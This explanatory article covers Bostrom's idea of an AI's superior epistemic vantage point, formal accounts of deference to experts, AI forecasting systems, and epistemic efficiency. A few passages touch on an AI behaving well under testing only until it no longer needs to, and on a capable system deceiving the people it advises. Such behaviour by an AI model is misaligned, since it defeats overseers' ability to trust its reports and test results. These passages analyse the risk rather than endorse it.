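# Superior epistemic vantage point: when an AI's beliefs are better than ours, and how to measure it

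## Where the idea comes from and what it compares

One person or machine has an epistemically superior vantage point over another when its beliefs are more likely to be true. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform humans at nearly every kind of thinking. He argued that if such a machine existed, people should adopt its opinion in place of their own wherever they could. The comparison has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans the machine is being compared with, on which questions, and by what measure.

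### Bostrom's principle and the problem behind it

Bostrom makes the claim in two sentences in chapter 13, where he calls it the "principle of epistemic deference". He says that a future superintelligence has a superior epistemic vantage point, meaning that "its beliefs are (probably, on most topics) more likely than ours to be true". He then concludes that people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

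The entry *Principle of epistemic deference* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, omits the words in brackets, so a reader who knew only that summary would take the claim to cover everything. Bostrom's version leaves room for topics on which people know better. In an endnote, he gives the example of what somebody is thinking at a particular moment, if the machine cannot scan brains. He then suggests that even this exception may be unnecessary, because a superintelligence with access to people's opinions could itself judge when those opinions deserve trust.

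Bostrom wanted the principle to help choose an AI's final goal, supposing that engineers could give it any goal they liked. He thought that people who tried to specify the goal directly would very probably get it wrong. Moral philosophers disagree with one another. In a survey he cites, 25.9% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), 23.6% toward consequentialism (which judges them by results) and 18.2% toward virtue ethics (which starts from good character), so most of them must be wrong. People in earlier centuries held moral beliefs that now look appalling, such as their acceptance of slavery, and Bostrom thought it very likely that people today also make grave moral errors. Even the right theory would leave gaps. Hedonism, on which only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, is among the simplest moral theories, but a programmer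 who adopted it would still have to decide whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one.

His proposed solution, which he calls indirect normativity, is to specify an abstract condition and let the machine work out which concrete values satisfy it. The main example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, an AI would act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only insofar as those wishes agree. Indirect normativity makes sense only if the machine would work out these values better than its makers could. The principle of epistemic deference generalizes this premise.

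Bostrom had made a more guarded version of the argument eleven years earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He held that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than humans, to the extent that those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. He thought the same of questions about which policies lead to which results. We can eventually check predictions about policy against the results, but we have no known correct answers against which to check a choice of final values. A record of accuracy is therefore hardest to get for choosing final values, which is the use Bostrom devised the principle for.

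### Credence, domain and deference

Much of the evidence on this subject concerns degrees of belief, although "more likely to be true" suggests beliefs that are simply right or wrong. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bostrom (2008) gives the example of a friend's birthday in *Everything*, a short essay on changing one's mind. Before she tells him the date, his credence that it is August 11 is about 1/365. Afterwards it is close to 1, but not 1, because one of them may have made a mistake or she may be deceiving him. Two people who both expect rain can have credences of 60% and 95%, and telling whose credences are better requires comparing them with the weather over a series of days.

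A domain is a class of questions on which we measure performance together, such as elections or results in neuroscience. Bostrom's 2003 paper said the chess computer Deep Blue was not a superintelligence because it was smart in only one narrow domain. How we define a domain can change our assessment. For example, a forecaster may have a good record on "the weather" because of a thousand temperature forecasts, yet be very bad at predicting hail.

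Deference means adopting another's credence, or letting it decide, in place of one's own judgment. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the complete form an exact definition. Suppose that a listener defers entirely to a weather forecaster. Then the listener's probability for rain, on learning that hers is 60%, is also 60%. In general, for any proposition H and any set of probabilities P′ that the adviser might turn out to have,

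P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H).

The left side is the listener's probability for H after learning the adviser's opinions, and the right side is the adviser's own probability for H. Elga thinks that people should almost never defer this completely. For example, if a forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, a sensible listener would conclude that something had gone wrong with the forecaster. Most real deference is partial. Whether an adviser has a better record is a separate question from how much deference that record justifies.

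### Three sources of a better vantage point

Elga divides trust in a good forecaster into two parts. The listener defers to her information, since she knows everything he knows about the weather and more, and to her judgment, the way she forms opinions from that information. Either can fail without the other: a visibly drunk forecaster may draw the wrong conclusion from excellent data, while a sober one may reason perfectly and still be wrong because she hasn't heard that somebody has been secretly seeding the clouds. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, makes the same division in explaining why people make mistakes. They have limited evidence, and they do not always respond to it in the best way.

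Judgment can go wrong in two ways, through faulty reasoning or bias, so one party can have the advantage in three places.

The simplest advantage is having more information. A commuter who has seen the notice that the 8:15 is cancelled has better beliefs about that train than a cleverer commuter who has not. Another advantage is reasoning better from the same information. Suppose two shoppers see a 750-gram jar for £3.00 and a one-kilogram jar for £3.80. Both can read the labels, but only the one who does the division knows that the larger jar is cheaper by weight. A third advantage is having less bias, which is a tendency to err in the same direction. A father may know his daughter's football team as well as the coach does and reason just as well, but still overestimate its chances every Saturday.

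*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model that divides a forecaster's advantage along similar lines. Bias has the meaning just given. Noise is scatter, as when the same person says 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday without learning anything in between. Information is the part of the forecast that tracks the outcome. In the everyday division, noise belongs under reasoning. The paper found that reducing noise played a consistent role in all three of the methods it studied for improving forecasts.

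The same model can be applied to AI forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model trained to forecast under different reward formulas, and splits each version's improvement over the untrained model into the three components. The version trained on the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) gained more from information than any other version and very little from reduced noise. A version trained on a logarithmic reward got a comparatively large share of its gain from reduced noise. Two others became noisier than the untrained model, which offset part of their gains from the other components. These figures are estimates from a model of the forecasts, and their sum differs from the observed improvement by one or two percentage points of the untrained model's score, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact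 shares.

The source of an advantage affects how long it lasts. If a system beats a doctor only because it has read a file that she hasn't, she can catch up by reading the file, but that won't help if the system beats her when both have read it. Bostrom's chapter also describes someone with every advantage at once, the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, who knows all the non-moral facts, thinks clearly and is free of bias. A real machine may be nothing like this. In 2003 Bostrom warned that artificial intellects might easily avoid some human biases and yet be prone to mistakes "that not even the most hapless human would make".

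### Which humans

Bostrom's principle compares the machine's beliefs with "ours" but doesn't specify who "we" are. The reference group could be, for example, a typical person, an expert, the best individual, or a group or institution with its tools.

Researchers do not agree on which humans to compare an AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses 24 experts with directly relevant research experience, many from leading laboratories. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline". This baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert, and because it combines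 the best attempts from many tasks, no single expert may be able to match it overall. In 2003, Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparison with the best human brains, and he thought that such a machine might do better science than all humans taken together.

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Three experts, a typical person and an AI system each give probabilities for three events, all of which then happen. The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

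| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ana (best expert) | 90% | 90% | 40% | 0.13 |
| Ben | 90% | 30% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Chloe | 20% | 90% | 90% | 0.22 |
| Median of the three experts | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01 |
| AI system | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.04 |

The system scores comfortably better than every individual but worse than the median forecast. Each expert made one bad mistake, each on a different event, so the median excludes the bad forecast each time. A weaker system that gave a 60% forecast for every event would score 0.16, which is better than the typical person and the average expert (0.17) but worse than Ana.

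A comparison with "the crowd" must also specify how the answers are combined, because the result depends on the method. The average of the three experts scores 0.09, better than any of them but worse than the system at 80%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Neither the median nor the average would have corrected the error if all three experts had misjudged the same event in the same direction.

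Published comparisons are often vague about this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled, who are often whoever was easy to find, such as graduate students or the researchers' collaborators. One remedy is a reporting standard such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which requires developers testing AI models in chemistry and biology to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers who call the baseline "expert" must also name the field of expertise.

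### Belief, action and intention

An AI with a superior epistemic vantage point has better beliefs than we do, but better beliefs do not guarantee better decisions. Petersen (2016) notes in *Superintelligence as superethical* that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Of these, only prediction is directly a matter of having accurate beliefs. A meteorologist may have the best forecast of a storm but be much worse than the harbour master at getting forty boats into shelter before it arrives.

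An AI with accurate beliefs does not necessarily have good goals. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that even if we could leave many decisions to a superintelligence, we would still need to choose its top-level goal carefully, because a machine could be right about nearly everything and want only to make paperclips. Petersen disputes part of this. He argues that programmers could not fully specify a complicated goal in advance, so the machine would have to learn it by making its own goals cohere with those of the people who built it, and eventually with everyone's, which comes close to ethical reasoning. But he admits that this argument would not apply to a machine with a simple enough goal, and he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

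A machine's intentions also affect what people can gain from its beliefs, because people receive only its statements. In his 2008 essay, Bostrom wrote that perhaps he should always defer to better-informed people, provided they were unbiased and gave their honest opinion, which he called a big proviso. A system with excellent credences and a reason to deceive would have the superior vantage point but be a bad adviser. Accuracy tests score what a system says during testing, so they are good evidence about its advice elsewhere only if it is equally candid there.

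### Why a threshold matters

The first use for a threshold is deciding when to rely on a system. For a hospital choosing between a program's estimate and its own staff's, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise make the judgment, using the tools they would otherwise use. It matters little how the program compares with the typical person, or with the best diagnostician in the world if she works elsewhere. The answer will differ between domains, so a hospital might reasonably rely on the program for reading scans but not for decisions about staffing.

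The second use is to recognise when people can no longer check the system unaided. While an expert is clearly more accurate than a machine, her disagreement is good evidence that the machine has made a mistake. As the machine improves, her disagreement becomes weaker evidence, and eventually it may suggest that she is the one who is mistaken. People may still be able to check a machine after it becomes better than they are at producing answers. Somebody who could never find the factors of a very large number can still check a proposed pair by multiplying them, and somebody who is less accurate overall may still be able to predict which way a system will err. There may be no check like multiplication for a forecast about the next decade or a judgment about values.

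Bostrom faced a version of this difficulty when he considered how to test whether each boost to artificial agents' abilities had corrupted their motives. The testers could validate their tests only on agents within the existing range of ability, but would have to apply them to more capable agents. He suggested small boosts and long trials, but conceded that both would slow a project down, which could put it at a disadvantage in a race.

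## When better beliefs give a reason to defer

Bostrom packs an argument into the two sentences of his principle. Set out as steps, it runs:

1. On most topics, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.
2. We can find out what it believes.
3. Therefore we should adopt its beliefs in place of our own.

Bostrom's words "whenever feasible" allow for cases in which we cannot find out. The machine might also mislead us. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* examines Bostrom's warning that an AI under test could behave well only until it no longer needed to. Even if the machine answers every question honestly, the conclusion does not follow, because a machine that is right more often than we are across a range of questions may be less likely to be right about the one we are asking.

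Suppose an AI and a person answer the same 100 questions. The AI gets 90 right and the person gets 80. Ten of the questions depend on local knowledge, such as whether the village pharmacy really opens on Saturdays. On those ten, the AI gets 2 right and the person gets 9.

| Questions | AI | Person | Person who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 general questions | 88 | 71 | 88 |
| 10 local questions | 2 | 9 | 9 |
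| All 100 | 90 | 80 | 97 |

If she has to trust either the AI or herself on every question, she should trust the AI. But if she can spot the ten local questions, she can score 97 by keeping her own answers to those and taking the AI's answers to the rest.

The benefit depends on her spotting the local questions. If she kept her own answers to ten questions picked at random, she would average 89, slightly worse than deferring throughout. But if she keeps her ten local answers, she can also wrongly keep about 37 general ones before she loses the whole benefit, because each lowers her score by about 0.19 of a point on average. This assumes that the 37 are typical of the 90 general questions. If she mostly keeps answers she is confidently wrong about, she will lose the benefit much sooner.

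Counting right answers also ignores how much harm the wrong ones do. Suppose an app identifies 95 mushrooms out of 100 correctly and a forager identifies 90. If the app's five mistakes are death caps that it labels edible, and the forager's ten are edible mushrooms that she throws away, nobody should rely on the app to decide what to eat. Bostrom's first step therefore supports deference most strongly when we have no idea which questions are the exceptions and no reason to think the AI's mistakes are worse than ours.

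### Experts, analysts and gurus

Philosophers have tried to say exactly what it is to treat someone as an expert. Elga takes his definition of complete deference from the logician Haim Gaifman, who in 1988 described what are now known as expert functions. For a single statement H, the rule is:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is t) = t.

Rules of this form are called Reflection principles. They describe how a listener responds to an expert, but not what the expert has done to earn that deference.

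The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two ways of earning it in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), a paper about objective chance, the kind of probability that a particular atom has of decaying within the year. A database expert deserves deference because she has more information. An analyst expert deserves it because she is better at judging what a given body of evidence supports, even if she has less evidence than you do. With a database expert, you can simply copy her probability. With an analyst you should copy the probability she gives to H on the assumption that your evidence, E, is true:

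P(H | E, and the analyst's probability for H given E is t) = t.

If a hospital program has test results that the doctor has not seen, she can treat it as a database expert. If its only advantage is that it interprets the same results better than she does, and she has also noticed that the patient is limping, she needs to know what it would conclude from both the results and the limp.

Elga makes a similar adjustment to his own definition. He calls an adviser a guru if you defer completely to her judgment but know something that she doesn't. Where P′ is her set of probabilities and X is your extra information, the rule is

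P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X).

If the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds, he should replace the forecaster's low probability of rain with the one she would have given if he had told her about the seeding.

A person can often type a missing fact into an AI system and ask again, whereas with a human forecaster they may have to guess what the forecaster would say if told. This would remove some of the ten local questions in the earlier example, because the person could tell the AI that the pharmacist's daughter plays football on Saturdays. It works only for knowledge that the person can put into words and realises is relevant.

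Elga limits deference partly because an adviser might make absurd forecasts, such as raining eggplants, and partly because we should never be certain of our own ability to pick out good advisers. The second reason means that even a perfect adviser would not deserve absolute trust. It applies to a superintelligence as much as to a weather forecaster, since we would have to use our own inferior judgment to decide that the superintelligence had the superior vantage point.

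### Experts who doubt themselves

The Reflection rule also leads to a contradiction when an expert is unsure of her own credences. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 70%, but she is only 80% sure that it is 70%. If you learn all her credences and follow the rule, you adopt every one of them, including her 80% credence in the statement "the forecaster's credence in rain is 70%". But you have just learned that this statement is true, so your credence in it must be 100%.

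In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call experts modest if they are unsure of their own credences. They show that nobody who leaves open even a small possibility that an expert is modest can fully obey the rule. Yet we do defer to people who might doubt themselves. An AI model that gives slightly different probabilities each time somebody asks might well be modest too.

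The usual repair is a rule called New Reflection, under which you adopt the credences that the expert would have if she learned what her credences were. In the example, the forecaster would then be certain, as you are, that her credence in rain had been 70%, which removes the contradiction. But the rule also allows you to "defer" to someone who is always wrong. Dorst and colleagues describe a case with two possibilities, A and B, in which the supposed expert gives a probability of 20% to whichever is true. A listener who knows this, and who is 50–50 between A and B, satisfies New Reflection, because both he and she could work out the truth on learning what her credences were. But if he let her place an even bet of £1 on his behalf, she would always lose it, whereas he would expect to break even if he chose for himself.

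### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues instead define deference in terms of decisions. On their account, you defer to an expert if, whatever the decision, you would rather base it on her probabilities than on your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert is supposed to pursue your goals using her view of the facts.

They then look for the condition on your opinions that matches this preference, and find it in what they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

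your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

If you learn only that the forecaster expects at least 10 millimetres of rain tomorrow, you should expect at least 10 millimetres too. Likewise, if you learn only that her estimate is at most some amount t, yours should be at most t. The condition also covers statements, because a true statement can count as 1 and a false one as 0, and your estimate of that quantity is your probability for the statement.

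Total Trust allows for modest experts. Suppose again that you are 50–50 between A and B. If A is true, the expert gives A 90%, and if B is true, she gives B 80%. If you learn that she gives A 90%, you can infer that A is true, so you move to 100% and break the Reflection rule. But you would still gladly let her bet for you, because she favours whichever possibility is true more strongly than you do.

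The paper's main theorem connects the condition on opinions to the preference about decisions when the number of possibilities is finite. A decision problem is any finite set of options whose payoffs depend on which possibility is actual. You totally trust an expert if and only if, for every decision problem, always taking an option that is best by the expert's probabilities has at least as high an expected payoff, by your own probabilities, as any option you could pick yourself.

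The condition has to hold for every quantity, not just every statement. Kevin Dorst had conjectured that a version restricted to statements would be enough, but his co-authors Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson used a computer to find a counterexample. In it, a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three possibilities is true. You give these possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so you expect to lose 0.26 by gambling. The expert has one of three sets of opinions, and you don't know which, but all three favor taking the gamble. You trust her about each statement, so you meet the restricted condition, but you still wouldn't want her to make this choice for you.

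### Accuracy and trust

The paper also proves that you totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if you expect it to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy (or equally accurate, if you are sure that the two estimates are the same). A measure is reasonable if anyone who uses it expects to do best by giving their honest estimate. The Brier score is one of infinitely many such measures, which differ in how much weight they give to errors in different parts of the range.

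Doing better on one measure is not enough to give us a reason to defer. The following medical case is adapted from an example by Dorst and colleagues. A patient has disease A, B or C, and a family doctor puts the probabilities at 40%, 10% and 50%. She knows how a specialist would respond. If the patient has C, the specialist will give the same probabilities. If the patient has A or B, the specialist will correctly rule out C and give A 90% and B 10%.

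The doctor expects the specialist's Brier score to be at least as good as her own on every statement about the diagnosis. On whether the patient has A, for example, she expects the specialist to score 0.165 and herself 0.24 (lower is better). But the specialist is overconfident in giving A 90% once C is ruled out. The doctor's own probabilities make A four times as likely as B, so A should get 80%.

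Now suppose a drastic treatment gains 15 points if the patient has A and loses 85 points otherwise. It is worth giving only if the probability of A is above 85%. The specialist would give it whenever she ruled out C. By the doctor's probabilities, that policy loses 2.5 points on average, so the doctor would do better to withhold the treatment. So even if a system has a better expected Brier score on every statement, there can be decisions we shouldn't hand over to it.

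Some philosophers have argued that the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy. If so, the link between expected accuracy and trust would no longer hold. Dorst and colleagues take the link as a reason to accept many measures, since it seems natural that we want to use an expert's opinions because we expect them to be more accurate. Whichever view is right, the probability at which a decision changes, 85% in this example, determines which of an AI system's errors matter to somebody deciding whether to rely on it.

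Both theorems start from your opinions about an expert and show what follows from them. They don't establish whether those opinions are right, so a person who is badly mistaken about a fraud may totally trust him. Checking the opinions requires evidence about the adviser's record on the relevant questions. The person with the ten local questions does not totally trust the AI across all 100, because she would lose by letting it make decisions that depend on the pharmacy's hours.

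### Trust on some questions only

Most deference is limited to a subject. Dorst and colleagues note that we might defer to the election analyst Nate Silver about who will win an election but not about the weather. They adapt Total Trust to this case by restricting it to quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question. If you would let the expert make every decision that depends on that question, then you totally trust her about it. They conjecture that the reverse also holds but do not prove it, so the theorem about letting the expert decide is less complete for the limited deference we would show to an AI.

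Limited trust differs from the copying rule even when the expert has no doubts about her own credences. In an example adapted from the paper, a forecaster will give rain a probability of 100%, 60% or 0%, and you think the chances of these three forecasts are a quarter, a half and a quarter. The extreme forecasts are always right, but you think it rains only half the time when she gives 60%. So you don't copy her 60%, but you still totally trust her about rain. Learning that her probability is at least 60% raises yours to 67%, and learning that it is at most 60% lowers yours to 33%.

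Suppose a bet wins you £1 if it rains and loses you £1.10 if it doesn't. Before hearing a forecast, you think the chance of rain is 50%, so you would decline. If you let the forecaster decide, she will bet when her forecast is 100% or 60%, and you expect to gain 22.5p. If you hear the forecast and decide for yourself, you will bet only when it is 100%, and you expect to gain 25p. Letting her decide is therefore better than deciding without her forecast, but hearing it and correcting for her known overconfidence is better still.

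Total Trust compares the expert's opinions with those you had before consulting her. So even when you totally trust her, your opinions after hearing hers may be better than both hers and your earlier ones. This matters for the dispute over what to do with your own reasons after hearing from an expert.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the decisions of a legitimate authority replace the reasons on which people would otherwise have acted. If two people ask an arbitrator to settle a quarrel, they are not supposed to weigh her ruling against the considerations she has already weighed. Raz called this preemption. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. In her view, an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. If the authority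 had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe that instead.

The 90 and 80 in the earlier example illustrate the case for preemption. If I am less reliable than the authority, I will usually make things worse when my own reasons lead me to depart from its view. I may also count the same evidence twice. A patient who thinks "the doctor says it isn't my heart, but my chest hurts" has forgotten that the doctor already took the pain into account.

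Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, criticises Zagzebski's position as it applies to English law on expert witnesses. He distinguishes a strong conception of authority, like hers, from a weak one, and argues that only the weak one is appropriate in court or wherever people must be able to justify publicly their reliance on experts. He also doubts that authority over belief is as similar to authority over action as she thinks. One difference is that drivers who second-guess a traffic officer may crash, even if some of them have judged the road better than she has, whereas privately doubting an expert's opinion does not create that kind of danger.

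On the rival view, an expert's opinion is evidence, often very strong, that we should combine with our other evidence. We can compare the two approaches by supposing that the AI and the person answer yes-or-no questions, that she can't tell which ones are local, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 74 questions out of 100 and be right on 97% of those. On the 26 where they disagree, the AI will be right about 69% of the time.

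If she lets the AI's answer replace her own reasons, she will be 90% confident in it every time. If she instead treats it as evidence alongside those reasons, her confidence in it will be 97% when they agree and 69% when they disagree. She will still give the AI's answer every time, because 69% is more than half, but using her own judgment, though it is less accurate than the AI's, will lower her expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.075.

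This calculation favours treating the AI's answer as evidence, but it assumes that she weighs the evidence correctly. If she and the AI have learned from the same sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. She may also give her own view more weight than its record deserves. If she overrules the AI in a quarter of their disagreements, chosen at random, she will average 87.5 correct answers instead of 90. Preemption is a sensible policy for someone who knows that she overrules good advice too often. But it is hard to defend as an account of what the evidence supports, because it requires her to ignore the difference between agreement and disagreement.

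A separate question is whether an AI can be an authority at all. On a common picture, an authority is someone who holds a belief and intends to pass it on, and it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. The philosopher Rico Hauswald considers this objection in his work on artificial epistemic authorities, and argues that AI systems could be authorities anyway. The formal accounts give him some support, since Dorst and colleagues count a body of evidence and the objective chances among their "experts", though neither has beliefs. Total Trust requires only that something yields probabilities, so it applies to a program whether or not the program has a mind. Zagzebski's arguments are harder to apply to AI, to the extent that they rest on respect for another thinker.

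### Heeding without deferring

The philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku object to simple deference for a different reason. They start from the Aristotelian view that living well involves exercising practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do, and that people keep this ability only by practising it. A judge who leaves sentencing to a program, or a manager who leaves hiring to one, gets less practice. This objection applies even if the program makes better decisions than they would.

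Tsai and Ku propose a principle of "epistemic heed", under which people should use their own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to a superintelligence's advice. Somebody who follows it first reaches her own judgment, then tries to understand the machine's opinion and the data or logic behind it, and compares the two. Where they differ, she takes the machine's superiority seriously and tends to follow its advice when that superiority is evident. She can also use the disagreement to find where her own reasoning went wrong.

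Tsai and Ku consider the objection that thinking over an already correct answer wastes effort, because it doesn't make the answer more correct. They reply that people care about more than efficiency. A person may walk to work for her health even though the bus is faster.

This is a good answer if the purpose is to preserve human judgment, but it doesn't settle the dispute about accuracy. Tsai and Ku assume a perfect superintelligence, and a person's own reasoning can't make her beliefs more accurate than those of a system that never makes mistakes. If the system is imperfect, her reasoning can improve accuracy, as the calculation about agreement showed, provided that she reaches her judgment before she sees the system's answer. Otherwise she may agree only because she has read it. The principle also gives little guidance for the hardest case, in which she has understood the machine's reasons,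 still disagrees, and must act. A "tendency" to follow its advice could mean that she defers nine times out of ten, or only six.

### A treaty at 1 per cent

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander faced this kind of disagreement. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to make a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic verification of what data centers were doing. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he reports that FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put its money and energy into making such a treaty happen. He writes that he had an "uh oh" moment but did not lose hope, and he decided that the question was probably not the kind AI forecasters are good at.

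He gives two reasons. First, AI forecasters have done well on questions such as who will win the next election, but there is less evidence about how well they predict long-term, society-wide and strange events. Second, AI experts, including many people from his own community, predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did. He admits that his position is "a bad look", because he predicts in the same essay that other people will be too stubborn to trust the machines.

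Under preemption, Alexander's credence should depend entirely on whether the systems are authorities on such treaties. If they are, he should set aside his own reasons for hope, and his credence should be about 1% or 2%. If they are not, preemption doesn't require him to change his credence. Neither result fits very well, because the question is partly about relations between two governments, where forecasters have a record, and partly about the future of AI, where he has some reason to doubt them.

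Alexander could also treat the forecasts as evidence and settle on a credence between his own and theirs. He does not state his own, so suppose it was 10% and the systems' joint forecast was 1.5%. Averaging the log odds of the two figures with equal weight would give him about 4%, and giving the systems only a quarter of the weight would give him about 6%. To stay at 10%, he would have to think that the forecasts were no evidence at all about the treaty. He shouldn't count the two systems as independent evidence, though, because companies usually make such forecasters by adding a research procedure to a leading general-purpose model, and the underlying models may share the same mistakes.

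How far Alexander should discount the forecasts depends on whether his reasons for doing so would have persuaded him before he saw the numbers. Elga describes two friends, equally good at judging horse races, who watch a close finish and are each confident that a different horse won. He argues that it would be absurd for one of them to treat the disagreement itself as evidence that she is the better judge. Likewise, Alexander can't infer from a disappointing answer that the question was unsuitable. An answer can be so bizarre that it discredits the adviser, but 1% is not a bizarre probability for an unprecedented treaty between two rivals.

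He could have given his first reason, that this treaty was unlike the questions on which the systems had been tested, before they answered. But he doesn't apply it consistently. Earlier in the essay, he asked the same two systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, which is also a long-term question unlike those they had been tested on. They gave 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%, and he found the agreement encouraging.

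The AI experts' record is more useful for telling the two cases apart because it concerns AI rather than colds, but it is still somewhat indirect evidence. The superforecasters they outperformed were human, and predicting how fast AI will improve is different from predicting whether two governments will sign an agreement. Some of the experts also want the treaty, so they may overestimate its chances.

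Alexander could have accepted the forecasts without giving up on the treaty. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on how valuable the treaty would be and how much the work would raise its chances, and a 1% chance of something enormously valuable can justify a lot of effort. The probability still matters to anyone deciding how to spend the money. If the treaty had no chance without the campaign, each dollar would do ten times as much good at a 10% chance of success as at 1%.

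He would have had a better case for discounting the forecasts if he had listed in advance the kinds of question on which he wouldn't defer. Evidence that the systems' probabilities for unprecedented agreements are usually too low would have been better still. He could then have predicted the direction of their error and raised the 1% accordingly instead of setting it aside.

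## Whether anyone can predict the system's errors

An adviser can be more accurate than you and still make mistakes you can predict. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has an entry titled *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. It calls a system epistemically efficient relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors there.

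In the entry's example, a superintelligence estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Its estimate could be far off, but we should not expect to know beforehand that it will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led us to expect this would also be available to the superintelligence, which would already have corrected its estimate.

Write X for the true value, A for the system's estimate and K for everything you know. The condition is then

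E(X − A | A, K) = 0.

The estimate's expected error is zero, given the estimate itself and everything else you know. So for an event that either happens (X = 1) or doesn't (X = 0), you should adopt the system's probability unchanged.

The formula resembles the Reflection rule, but K makes it stricter. Elga's guru, who has excellent judgment but lacks a fact that you have, fails the condition. The condition is also stricter than Total Trust, which lets you improve on an expert's forecast after hearing it. A system can fail even if its average error is zero. If it overrates every home team by 5 points and underrates every away team by 5, its errors cancel out, but anyone who knows where the match is being played can predict each one.

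The condition limits how predictable the direction of the errors can be, but the errors can still be large. For example, a system that gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin has a Brier score of 0.25, which is poor, but nobody can do better.

### More accurate but still correctable

Suppose 70% of the events in some class happen. An AI gives each event a 60% chance, and a person gives each 50%. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.22, which is better than the person's 0.25. But anyone who knows the AI's record can raise each 60% to 70% and get an expected score of 0.21. So the AI is more accurate than the person but not efficient relative to someone who has seen its record.

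A system that is efficient relative to you is at least as accurate as you are, though a more accurate system need not be efficient. Efficiency means that the system's errors are unrelated to anything you know, including the gap between its forecast and yours. Your expected Brier score therefore equals the system's plus the average squared gap between the two forecasts, so moving away from its forecast can only add error.

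Finding a correctable error takes data. If a system gives a 60% probability to events that actually happen 70% of the time, the observed frequency after 20 events would typically differ from 70% by about 10 points through luck alone, so nobody could tell whether 60% was too low. After 100 events, the typical difference is less than 5 points, and a 10-point error begins to be detectable.

### Prices and strategies

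Arbital compares an efficient system to the market for heavily traded shares. Share prices are often wrong, and sometimes fall sharply when traders find out. But nobody can reliably predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of large American companies, because other traders would already have acted on the same information. A commenter under the entry describes feeling, in a trading game against much better players, that the market might well be wrong and a bet might make money, but that any bet would lose on average.

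Smaller markets are easier to beat. On Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the price works as a probability. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Its rival FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. The first return is one of the best in Kalshi's history, so it isn't typical, and the second covers only a few months. Still, luck probably doesn't explain multiplying a stake by 55,000. It is more likely that the AI could predict which way some prices were wrong, though a casual bettor may not have been able to. Predictable errors tend to disappear once somebody profits from them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports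 that the developer told Scott Alexander he could not repeat the feat, because his AI had already made the easy profits and others with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

A market price is only an estimate, and Arbital treats choosing good strategies as a separate property, called instrumental efficiency. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Suppose someone claims a very capable machine built to make paperclips would follow plan X, but you think plan Y would make more. If the machine is instrumentally efficient relative to you, either it won't follow X or you have misjudged one of the plans.

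An ordinary player can almost never predict a modern chess program's errors. If the program makes a move that looks strange, the player should conclude that the move is good rather than a mistake. A company's errors are much easier to predict. Its share price often jumps when it sacks a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. The investors could see the error but had no way to profit by correcting it, so it lasted. The share price may have been efficient throughout, even though the company's choices were not.

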